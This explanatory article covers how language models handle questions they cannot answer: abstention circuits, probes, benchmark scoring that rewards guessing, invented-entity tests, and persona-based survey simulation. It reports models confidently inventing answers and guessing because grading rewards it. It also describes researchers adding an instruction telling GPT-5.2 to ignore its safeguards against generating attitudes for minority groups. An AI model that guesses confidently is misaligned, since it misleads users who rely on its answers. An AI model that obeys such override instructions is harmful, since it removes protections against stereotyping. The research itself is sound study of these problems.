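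Removing components gave less clear results. Without the abstention-promoting group, 17.1 percent of all test cases switched from declining to answering, and 7.8 percent switched the other way. Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini account for this imbalance; the other eight models averaged 9.2 and 9.5 percent. Removing the commitment-promoting group switched 31.7 percent of cases to answering and only 3.4 percent to declining, the opposite of the expected effect. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components carry much of the information that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions. Consistent with this, AUROC fell by 0.17 without them, compared with 0.07 without randomly chosen components.

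The labels can also mislead. The sorting rule compares a component's contributions on the two kinds of question, so a component labelled "abstention-promoting" may push towards answering on both. The experiments give good evidence that a small set of components matters for the decision. There is weaker support for the idea that a late push towards abstaining fails to stop an early push towards answering.

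The circuit nevertheless contains information that the model's own choice does not reflect. A small network given each component's contribution separately chose correctly 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for the sign of Δ. It cut refusals of answerable questions from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. A similar network given random components outside the circuit chose correctly 69.4 percent of the time. The improvement carried over to two new question collections, where accuracy rose by 6.9 points on average, and to models with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

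None of these tests covers a fact like Kalai's birthday, which has an answer that is missing from the training data. Some of the errors are also mild. When asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, Llama 3B answered yes. KUQ labels the question unanswerable, so the reply counts as a failure to abstain.

### Does a model know that it does not know?

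A model may have a usable internal signal that it lacks an answer and still not act on it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the smaller Gemma 2 about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, distinguished the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer onwards. The model still invented answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things.

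The researchers compared the pattern that distinguishes invented from real entities with the pattern that produces a refusal. The two were nearly at right angles (83 degrees), so strengthening one adds little of the other. Turning the first pattern 15 degrees towards the second worked better. It raised refusals from 13 to 60 percent for plausible inventions such as the Treaty of Valmora, with one mistaken refusal in 55 questions about real entities.

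The perfect detection score may be partly due to names that look invented, though a single attention head also distinguished obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly. Galeone and colleagues strengthened an "unknown" feature at layer 22 of 26 and saw no change in refusals, which seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' result on the same model. The choice of layer may explain the difference, because Ferrando and colleagues used features nearer the middle of the model, before the attention heads that fetch facts.

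Internal signals can also be more accurate than the confidence a model states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a model trained to forecast events. The model was right 70 percent of the time when it stated a probability of 93 percent, and 44 percent of the time when it stated 75 percent. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for its stated probabilities and 4.4 for a probe that read its internal signals. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a model's internal numbers showed that its input was corrupted, while its stated confidence mainly tracked whether the final answer looked plausible.

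A probe can score well without detecting what the model knows. If a question mentions 2025 and the model's data end in 2023, a probe can predict a wrong answer from the date alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared probes with classifiers that saw only basic information about the question, such as its text and subject. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, the internal numbers improved predictions of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise.

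The text of an answer can predict whether it is correct as well as the model's internal numbers can. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple properties of the answer, including its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe of the model's internal numbers. The models tested mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that internal numbers added little to the prediction early in the reasoning, after accounting for question difficulty. But they could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty alone cannot do.

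The internal signal that leads a model to abstain may be a poor indicator of whether its answer is true. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that in Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, internal confidence drove abstention, but a probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. It is therefore too strong to say that a model knows when it does not know. Its signals of familiarity and confidence often fall when a fact is missing, but they don't directly measure whether the model has the fact.

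### Differences between models

Not every model declines by default. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, and it declined 147 of them, all about events after its knowledge cutoff. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei searched 32,768 features and found none that marked invented answers in general. This model seems to produce invented answers by the same process as its other answers, but without the relevant fact.

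Strengthening the refusal pattern in Qwen caused every previously wrong reply to begin with a phrase typical of refusals, such as "As of". Only 30 percent of these replies became actual refusals, and most of the rest still gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words had about the same effect. Weakening the pattern turned 77 percent of refusals into wrong answers, so the model had mostly refused questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

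By contrast, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model declined 97.5 percent of the questions about events after its cutoff that it didn't answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training is responsible. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had confidently answered wrong, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no such stage. Llama's internal numbers also predicted correctness much better. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, predictions from them beat those of the question-only classifiers by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for a Qwen model larger than Llama. Size therefore doesn't explain the gap, but too few model families were compared to rule out some other difference between them.

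Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Haiku as models that decline by default, which is hard to reconcile with the 70 percent rate of invented answers that Galeone and colleagues observed. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters declined all of Galeone and colleagues' questions about invented things, even though its detection and refusal patterns were also nearly at right angles. It must connect unfamiliarity to refusal in a way the researchers did not find.

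## How grading rewards guessing, and how often current models still guess

Post-training can teach a model to decline when it lacks a fact, as Meta seems to have done with Llama 3. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to prioritize this, because the benchmarks they use to compare models give no credit for declining.

Most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns on average

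p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

points, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing is therefore better at any confidence above zero. A model that picks a random date for each of 3,650 unknown birthdays will get about 10 right, so it scores 10 points more than a model that admits it doesn't know. Its 3,640 false statements cost it nothing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks replies on a scale from 1 to 10, and under the marking guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with some invented content. Three of the other nine also use a language model to mark answers, and the model occasionally accepts a convincing wrong answer.

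Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers often uses the same scoring. This training makes rewarded replies more likely, and a guess is sometimes rewarded while "I don't know" never is. Post-training also pushes in the other direction, for example by making models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The argument therefore explains why some guessing survives post-training, but it doesn't imply that all of it should.

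### Announcing a penalty for errors

Some national exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models and stating the rule in each question. The instructions would give a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A right answer would still earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0. The average score for answering is then

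p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The original paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60 percent sure loses 0.6. At exactly 75 percent, answering and abstaining are worth the same. With t = 0.9 an error costs 9 points, and t = 0 gives the usual scoring.

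The table shows how much the penalty matters, using results that Kalai and colleagues quote for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows show scores for the same answers under different penalties, and the last column is for a hypothetical model that never answers.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
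| Right | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 | 0 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 | 100 |
| Score, errors cost 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Score, errors cost 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Score, errors cost 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Deducting even 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. Nobody told either model about a penalty, so the lower rows show how the same answers would score under a stricter rule, not how well the models could do if they knew the rule.

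If the penalty for errors is secret, no single level of caution is best. A model that answers whenever it is more than 50 percent sure will do well when the penalty is 1 point and badly when it is 9. Announcing the threshold in the instructions lets one model adjust to each penalty. An auditor can then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises, and whether the answers it still gives are accurate enough.

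A model can follow the rule only as well as it can judge its own confidence. The forecasting model from the previous section, which was right only 44 percent of the time when it stated 75 percent confidence, would lose an average of 1.24 points on each such question it answered at t = 0.75. The rule also treats all errors alike, so a date wrong by one day loses as many points as one wrong by a century. Kalai and colleagues accept this because setting penalties by likely harm would require a different penalty for every question, use and group of users.

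They are more insistent that the penalties be added to established benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. Researchers have built many separate tests of hallucination, but a model that does well on those can still lose points on the far more numerous tests that reward guessing.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

The example answers used in post-training can also encourage guessing. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model by training it further on a small set of examples, one of which gives 1 April as Mia Holdner's birthday. If the model learned this date in pretraining, the example teaches it to answer from memory. Otherwise, the model can match the example only by stating a date it has no basis for. After many examples like this, it may learn to give a specific date whenever someone asks for the birthday of a person it doesn't recognise.

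Two studies from 2024 support this account. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures of facts it already knew and facts new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly and hallucinated more as it learned them. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination can fall early in this kind of training and rise later, so stopping early helps.

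Kang and colleagues found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's replies to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning. If those answers are specific facts, the model learns to give specific answers. If the developer replaces them with "I don't know", the model tends to say that instead. To write good examples, a developer must therefore first find out what the base model knows.

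In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) changed the reward instead of the examples. Their model states an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, so the average reward is highest when q equals the probability that the answer is right. A random birthday stated with full confidence gets an average reward of about −0.99, while the same guess with a stated confidence of 1/365 gets almost zero.

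This reward substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. A model trained with it still guesses a birthday instead of abstaining, but it gives the guess a low confidence score, and whoever uses the answer must decide which scores are too low to accept.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Researchers can measure guessing by asking models about invented things, since no training data could contain the answer. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, generated 62,411 such names. For technical terms, they replaced words in real terms with other words or blends of words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, they attached a common pattern to an unrelated name, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded every name that appeared in a collection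 of 3.4 billion documents. A web search on a subset suggested that 4.6 percent of the remaining names exist, but removing these did not change the findings.

The researchers asked whether each thing exists, what its name means, and when and where it originated. A second language model judged whether each reply abstained, and replies that did not abstain counted as hallucinations. Six widely used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the whole set. They invented a meaning for the name 33.4 percent of the time, but wrongly confirmed the thing's existence only 16.2 percent of the time. Across all question types, hallucination rates ranged from 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

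Models therefore often explain a term that they would have rejected if asked whether it exists. Asking what a term means implies that it exists, and models tend to answer as if it does. A smaller test, using about 1,000 invented terms, included more models. The table shows the percentage of replies that were hallucinations for some of these models.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
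|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 |

Larger models were not reliably better, as the two Llama models show. GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, was among the best at rejecting invented terms but among the worst at declining to explain them. It did better with more reasoning, so long reasoning can't be the cause of the problem. *AbstentionBench* also found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Google's newer models were not consistently better than its older ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash explained more of the invented terms than Gemini 2.5 Flash (42 percent against 33),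 but it gave dates for far fewer of the invented events and other named things (14 percent against 38).

The figures for meanings probably overstate the problem somewhat. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so a model can sensibly infer that the term means skin inflammation caused by levamisole. That reply still counts as a hallucination unless it expresses doubt about the term. Nobody can infer a date this way, so the third column is better evidence of invention.

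A reply that declines to answer can also contain invented content. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false or invented claims in 17 percent of them. When asked about the "Delta Air train crash", which never happened, Qwen 3 8B correctly answered that it knew of no such event, but then added that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

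### The cost of abstaining too often

A model could score perfectly on PhantomBench by refusing every question, so Jung and Gonen also asked about common real concepts, each of which appears at least 500 times in the document collection. The three models that abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real concepts. Part of their apparent caution is a general readiness to decline. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they strengthened the components that promote abstention.

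Some of the abstentions on real concepts were reasonable. The researchers asked where and when each concept originated, even for concepts with no clear place or date of origin. Models often declined to answer for that reason, while accepting that the concept exists. The rate of abstention on real concepts is therefore higher than the rate of needless refusals.

The models' behaviour on invented names also resembles their behaviour on rare real ones, which appear no more than 15 times in the collection. Over 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare concepts, compared with 0.31 for common concepts. So a model that refuses to discuss invented diseases will tend to refuse questions about rare diseases too, even when it has learned something useful about them.

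### Accuracy and hallucination rate

The only right answer to a PhantomBench question is that something doesn't exist. Measuring how knowledge and guessing combine requires hard questions that do have answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *AA-Omniscience*, for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. An AI agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software. To answer one of them, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

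Models answer from memory, without a web search or other tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. Suppose a model gets c of N questions right and i wrong, and abstains or is partly right on the rest. Three measures follow:

- Accuracy = c/N
- Hallucination rate = i/(N − c)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i)/N

When a model doesn't get a question right, it has either answered wrongly, given a partly right answer or abstained. The hallucination rate is the share of these questions that it answered wrongly. The net score deducts 1 point per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 percent. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested had a net score above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth.

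The table below shows results for some leading models since then, in percent. The last column is 100 minus accuracy, multiplied by the hallucination rate. For Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.2, the last two columns are instead calculated from accuracy and net score.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 49 | 31 |
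| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54 | 88 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 64 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 73 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 57 | 12 |

The figures for Gemini come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision of the test that is harder because it leaves out questions most models now get right. Fable 5.2 still has the highest accuracy in the table.

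The share of all questions that Anthropic's best model got wrong fell from 31 percent with Claude 4.1 Opus to 12 percent with Claude Fable 5.2, but the hallucination rate did not fall. Fable 5.2 makes fewer errors because it knows more, but when it doesn't get a question right, it still guesses wrongly more than half the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise attributed Fable 5's lead in June mainly to higher accuracy, which tends to rise with model size among open models.

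More guessing can leave the net score unchanged. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 percent of the questions. Compared with Fable 5, its share of all questions answered correctly was 1.8 percentage points higher and its share answered wrongly was about 1.8 points higher, so both models have a net score of about 43. If each wrong answer carried a 3-point penalty, Fable 5.1 would have scored lower than Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 also answers more often when uncertain than its predecessor did, and that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 percent.

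Google's models have gone in the opposite direction. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon (Medium) and Argon (High), have a hallucination rate of 4 percent on the revised test, the lowest that Artificial Analysis lists. About a year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was 88 percent on the original questions. The change of questions can't plausibly explain the whole drop. A leading developer can evidently train a capable model to abstain, even though most benchmarks still reward guessing.

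This caution may reduce the number of right answers. Fable 5.2, run at different levels of reasoning effort, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) can therefore score no higher than 64. Given its hallucination rate of 4 percent, it gets at most about 66 percent of the questions right, compared with 79 percent for Fable 5.2. Which model is preferable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each error subtracted 3 points, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43, and a model with a 4 percent hallucination rate would beat it with an accuracy of just 50 percent.

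A low hallucination rate is weak evidence of a model's knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis. Abstaining can be easier for a model with very little knowledge. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model with no Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some Māori has to work out whether it has enough to answer. The rate is also based on different questions for different models. Fable 5.2's covers the hardest fifth of the test, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's covers more than four-fifths of it.

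Artificial Analysis has now done roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for by including a measure of guessing in its main ranking. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10 percent of the overall score and 1 minus the hallucination rate another 5 percent. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined. Under this formula, one more correct answer can lower a strong model's score. A model that gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9, earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 2.14 for not hallucinating, or 10.04 in total. If it correctly answers one of the 9 it had declined, it earns 8.0 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.0. The total falls because the same 12 errors are now a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. A fixed deduction per error,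 as in the threshold rule, avoids this problem.

### What web search changes

All of these results measure what models can answer from memory, but many commercial chatbots now search the web before they reply. Google DeepMind (2025) reports results with and without search separately. Gemini 3 Pro made 55 percent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that allow a search, and 35 percent fewer on questions that models must answer from memory. The two sets contain different questions, so comparing them does not show how much a search helps with any particular question.

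Web search can supply a missing fact or help a model recognise that there is nothing to find. Jung and Gonen noticed, but did not measure, that chatbots with web access often correctly abstain when asked about names the two had made up, probably because the search returns no matches. They expect search to help less with rare things that do exist, because it may return a few pages that the model misinterprets. In languages with less text online, an empty result is also weaker evidence that something doesn't exist. Privacy or safety concerns may prevent hospitals and security agencies from allowing searches at all.

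Jackson and colleagues point out that poorly calibrated models may search when they could already answer correctly and fail to search when they couldn't. They suggest that a small model with a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, could work well with a search tool because it seldom answers when it should look something up.

The scoring argument also applies to models that can search. If a search doesn't settle a question and the benchmark gives no points for "I don't know", guessing still has the higher expected score.

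## How a survey prompt produces an opinion where data are missing

A chatbot can decline to guess a stranger's birthday, but a survey prompt usually asks it to choose one answer from a fixed list on someone else's behalf. Every persona therefore gets an opinion, whether or not the training data contain anything about how such people think. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, gives one such prompt in full, with its results, so we can follow a question from the persona to the final percentage. Morris wrote the study for Verasight, which sells human surveys and so has a commercial interest in finding that simulated ones don't work.

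### From persona to percentage

In June 2025, Verasight surveyed 1,500 American adults from its online panel. Morris built a persona from each person's age, gender, race or ethnicity, education, income, state, region, ideology and party. One persona is a 61-year-old white woman in Florida who has a bachelor's degree, makes between $50,000 and $75,000 a year, and identifies as a moderate and an independent.

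For each of the 1,500 personas, a program sent the model an instruction to act as a substitute for a human respondent, followed by the persona, the question and the answer options. The model had to choose the most likely response given the question and persona, and to answer "using only one of the given responses, verbatim". The program then counted the answers.

Pollsters also weight their samples by counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. Morris weighted the simulated sample the same way as the human one, so the two samples contain the same mix of people, and any gap between them comes from the answers.

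One question was whether people approved of how Donald Trump was handling his job as president. Another was about a proposal to limit cities' power to pass zoning rules that stop developers from building apartments and townhouses. The proposal is part of what its supporters call the Abundance Agenda. The question described the change as allowing more homes but taking some control away from local communities. Both questions included "Don't know/not sure" as an answer. The table shows the results in percent.

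| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Trump: approve | 42 | 39 |
| Trump: disapprove | 55 | 60 |
| Trump: don't know | 3 | 0 |
| Zoning: limit local rules | 28 | 59 |
| Zoning: keep rules unchanged | 43 | 41 |
| Zoning: don't know | 29 | 0 |

The approval figures come from GPT-4o mini, the most accurate of six OpenAI models. Futurism lists the others as GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, GPT-4o and o4-mini. According to the summary quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the average error per answer option ranged from 4 percentage points for the best model to 23 for the worst on Trump approval and a question about which party should control Congress. The newer models o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released after Morris had drafted the study, did worse than GPT-4o mini, so a newer model was not a safer choice. A researcher could not have known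 which model to pick without a human benchmark.

Even the best model, which had a small average error on Trump approval, made larger errors for subgroups and individuals. It put disapproval among Black adults at 85 percent, compared with 70 percent in the human survey. It also predicted approval for about 20 percent of the people who disapproved of Trump, and disapproval for a similar share of those who approved. Many of these errors cancel out in the overall approval figure.

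On zoning, the average error was about 21 points, and the model showed the wrong side ahead. The missing don't-know answers don't fully explain this. Among people who gave an opinion, 39 percent wanted to limit local rules, still 20 points below the model's figure. Even if every undecided person had chosen to limit the rules, support would have reached only 57 percent.

A poll of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which accounts for chance in who is sampled. It doesn't measure whether a model's answers resemble people's. Putting the zoning question to 10,000 personas of the same kind would have narrowed the margin but left the 31-point error on support.

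### How new was the zoning question?

Morris uses zoning as an out-of-sample question because, he says, the issue arose after the model's knowledge cutoff, which he gives as September 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* page gives the cutoff as 1 October 2023. The debate predates both. In 2019, Oregon passed a law requiring its larger cities to allow buildings with several homes in areas zoned for single houses, and in January 2022 the journalist Derek Thompson called for an "abundance agenda" in *The Atlantic*. A model also didn't need to have seen the name, because the question explains the proposal.

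The Trump question was arguably newer. Trump's second term began in January 2025, after both possible cutoffs, so the training data held no polls of how Americans rated it. The model still came close, probably because approval of Trump follows party, as it did throughout his first term. Views on zoning don't divide neatly by party, as Morris points out, so the persona was much less useful for predicting an answer.

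GPT-4o mini most likely lacked data on how many Americans would give each answer to this particular question. It had plenty of arguments about zoning to draw on, but people who write about zoning usually have a view on it. People who have never thought about the subject write little about it, although they made up as much as 29 percent of Verasight's sample.

### No room for the model to abstain

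If the Floridian in the example has no opinion on zoning, "Don't know/not sure" is the right answer for her persona. But if she has a firm opinion and the model has no information about what people like her think, the prompt offers no suitable answer. If the model chose "Don't know/not sure" to signal its own ignorance, the pollster would record that as her answer.

A separate reply, such as "no basis for a prediction", would distinguish the two. The pollster could also use its frequency to identify which results were guesswork. Morris's prompt doesn't allow such a reply because it accepts only the listed responses. The model's usual signals of unfamiliarity may not help either. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an unknown name made the model more likely to decline to answer, but a description of a 61-year-old Floridian contains nothing unfamiliar.

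Researchers sometimes deliberately override a model's refusals. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2 and a new survey of 2,000 adults. The newer model had safeguards against generating attitudes for members of minority groups, so they added an instruction to ignore these restrictions. The safeguards are presumably meant to prevent stereotyping rather than to flag missing data, but overriding them also removes one of the few ways the model could still decline to answer for a group.

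The scoring method can then hide that don't-knows are missing. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compares models with people in two large surveys, the ANES and the World Values Survey. The researchers give the models only the substantive options, and they drop "Don't know" and refusals from the human data before rescaling the rest to 100 percent. They leave an abstention option to future work. The comparison is fair because both sides choose from the same list. Applied to zoning, however, this method would compare the model's 59 to 41 with a human 39 to 61 and leave out the almost three in ten Americans who had no view.

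### The commonest answer in every cell

Morris's prompt offered a don't-know option, but his best model selected it so rarely that the share of don't-know answers rounded to zero. One reason is the prompt's instruction to return the most likely response.

Call the people who share a persona's traits a cell. Write w(c) for the proportion of the population in cell c, and p(k | c) for the probability that someone in that cell gives answer k. The poll should report

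share of k = Σ w(c) × p(k | c), summed over all cells.

A model that always returns the likeliest answer produces something else:

share of k = Σ w(c), summed only over cells where k is the likeliest answer.

An answer that comes second in every cell therefore gets no responses at all. With three options, the likeliest must have a probability of at least one third, so an option with 29 percent in every cell can never win. Here is an invented example with two cells, in percent:

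| | Share of adults | Limit rules | Keep rules | Don't know | Model returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 59 | 36 | 35 | 29 | Limit rules |
| Cell B | 41 | 16 | 55 | 29 | Keep rules |
| True result | 100 | 28 | 43 | 29 | |
| Simulated result | 100 | 59 | 41 | 0 | |

The bottom two rows match what Verasight found for people and for the model. The model in the example has perfect information about both cells, yet it gives no don't-know answers and reverses the majority. The process behind the real zoning answers was surely messier, and there is no evidence that GPT-4o mini had the right percentages. But a result like Verasight's doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, because the rule for choosing an answer could produce the same error.

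In Verasight's online tables for the GPT-5.2 study, 43 percent of people said an undergraduate degree was "somewhat important" in today's job market. This was the most common answer in every age, income, gender, education, party and racial group in the tables, and GPT-5.2 gave it for 100 percent of the personas. No persona answered "extremely important", as 20 percent of people did, or gave any of the other three answers, which 38 percent of people chose.

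The model can also be wrong about which answer is most common. When Verasight asked how often it had been easy to get healthcare in the past six months, 43 percent of people said "always". That was the most common answer at every income level, but no persona gave it. The model answered "sometimes" for every persona making under $50,000 and "usually" for 96 percent of those making over $150,000. Income mattered far less in the human survey, where "always" rose from 40 to 50 percent between the same two groups.

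Morris and Leff plotted the simulated percentages for 305 answer options across the study against the human ones and fitted a line with a slope of 0.82. Since a perfect match would have a slope of 1, they suggest that the model drifts towards evenly spread answers when it is uncertain. The tables on degrees and healthcare show the opposite. A slope below 1 is also weak evidence of even spreading, because it can arise when a model puts its answers on the wrong options.

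Models do even worse on questions that allow several answers. In the same survey, GPT-5.2 never chose 24 of the 77 options for any persona, including one that 40 percent of people had selected. Morris and Leff dropped these questions from their main analysis and advise against simulating them. Doudkin ran panels of up to 500 personas on three such questions with several models. In 66 of the 128 combinations of model and option, no persona chose the option.

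Deleting "most likely" from the prompt may not be enough to fix this. Doudkin's prompt told models to answer according to what is typical and plausible for someone with the persona's characteristics. On one question, he tried removing this instruction or asking for one randomly drawn person instead, but neither changed the number of answer options that no persona chose. Changing the sampling randomness made little difference to his results. His 500 personas also had only 57 to 120 distinct descriptions, which limited the variety of answers.

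The concentration is less extreme in some studies. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares human answers with those from Gemini and GPT-5-mini on ten questions about politics and trust in other people. On average, the most common answer to a question made up 31 percent of human responses and about 50 percent of each model's simulated responses.

### Asking for the whole distribution

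A researcher can ask the model to state what percentage of a group would give each answer, instead of asking for one person's answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares this method with two others. In one, the researcher reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options as its next token, which is the distribution its random sampling would draw from. In the other, the researcher asks the model to write a sequence of 30 answers, as if from 30 members of the group.

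Meister and colleagues first tested the methods on a coin flip. The prompt stated the coin's probability of landing heads and asked the model to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated ones, but it came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages. So a model can have a distribution available and still fail to sample from it. They note that token probabilities tend to concentrate on a few answers, especially in models trained on human ratings.

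They then tested models on opinions about politics, cultural values and books. To score a model, they added up the absolute differences between its percentages and the human ones, halved the total and wrote it as a fraction. The score equals the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the human percentages, so lower is better. Verasight's zoning result would score 0.31, because 31 percent of the simulated answers would have to move from "limit" to the other two options.

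| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not given |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

A baseline that gave every option the same percentage, using no information about the group, scored 0.363. The token probabilities of all three models scored worse. A baseline that assigned everyone the group's true most common answer scored worst, at about 0.71. Part of the error in the middle column is unavoidable, because 30 answers can only approximate a distribution. Even 30 answers drawn from the human data would score 0.115.

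These models are now old, but Doudkin found a similar advantage with newer ones. In all eight comparisons on questions without a limit on the number of answers, asking each persona for the probability of each option reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 points and left no option empty. Leaving no option empty is easy with this method, because the model only has to give each option a probability above zero.

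The method failed on a German question that allowed at most two answers. The probabilities from two models added up to 620 and 760 percent, compared with 192 percent for people. The error grew until Doudkin scaled the probabilities down to fit the limit.

Estimating a population's answers may not require personas. Doudkin also asked models directly what percentage of the population would choose each option. The average error was 6.3 points, against 12.4 for panels of personas that had to pick an answer, and asking directly was more accurate in all nine comparisons. However, the survey results were public, so a model could have partly memorized them. For three demographic groups with unpublished results, neither method did better than repeating the national figures. Asking for a distribution is a better way to find out what a model has learned about a population. If it has learned nothing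 about a group, the percentages are still invented, although they can include a share for "don't know".

### People also invent opinions

People also give opinions on things they know nothing about. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. The share fell to around one in ten when interviewers first offered people the chance to say they had no opinion. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found much the same with two real but obscure bills.

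Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, asked different parts of an American sample different versions of questions about three invented issues. They attribute the answers largely to pressure from how the questions were asked and how "don't know" replies were handled. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would also evaluate policy issues that don't exist.

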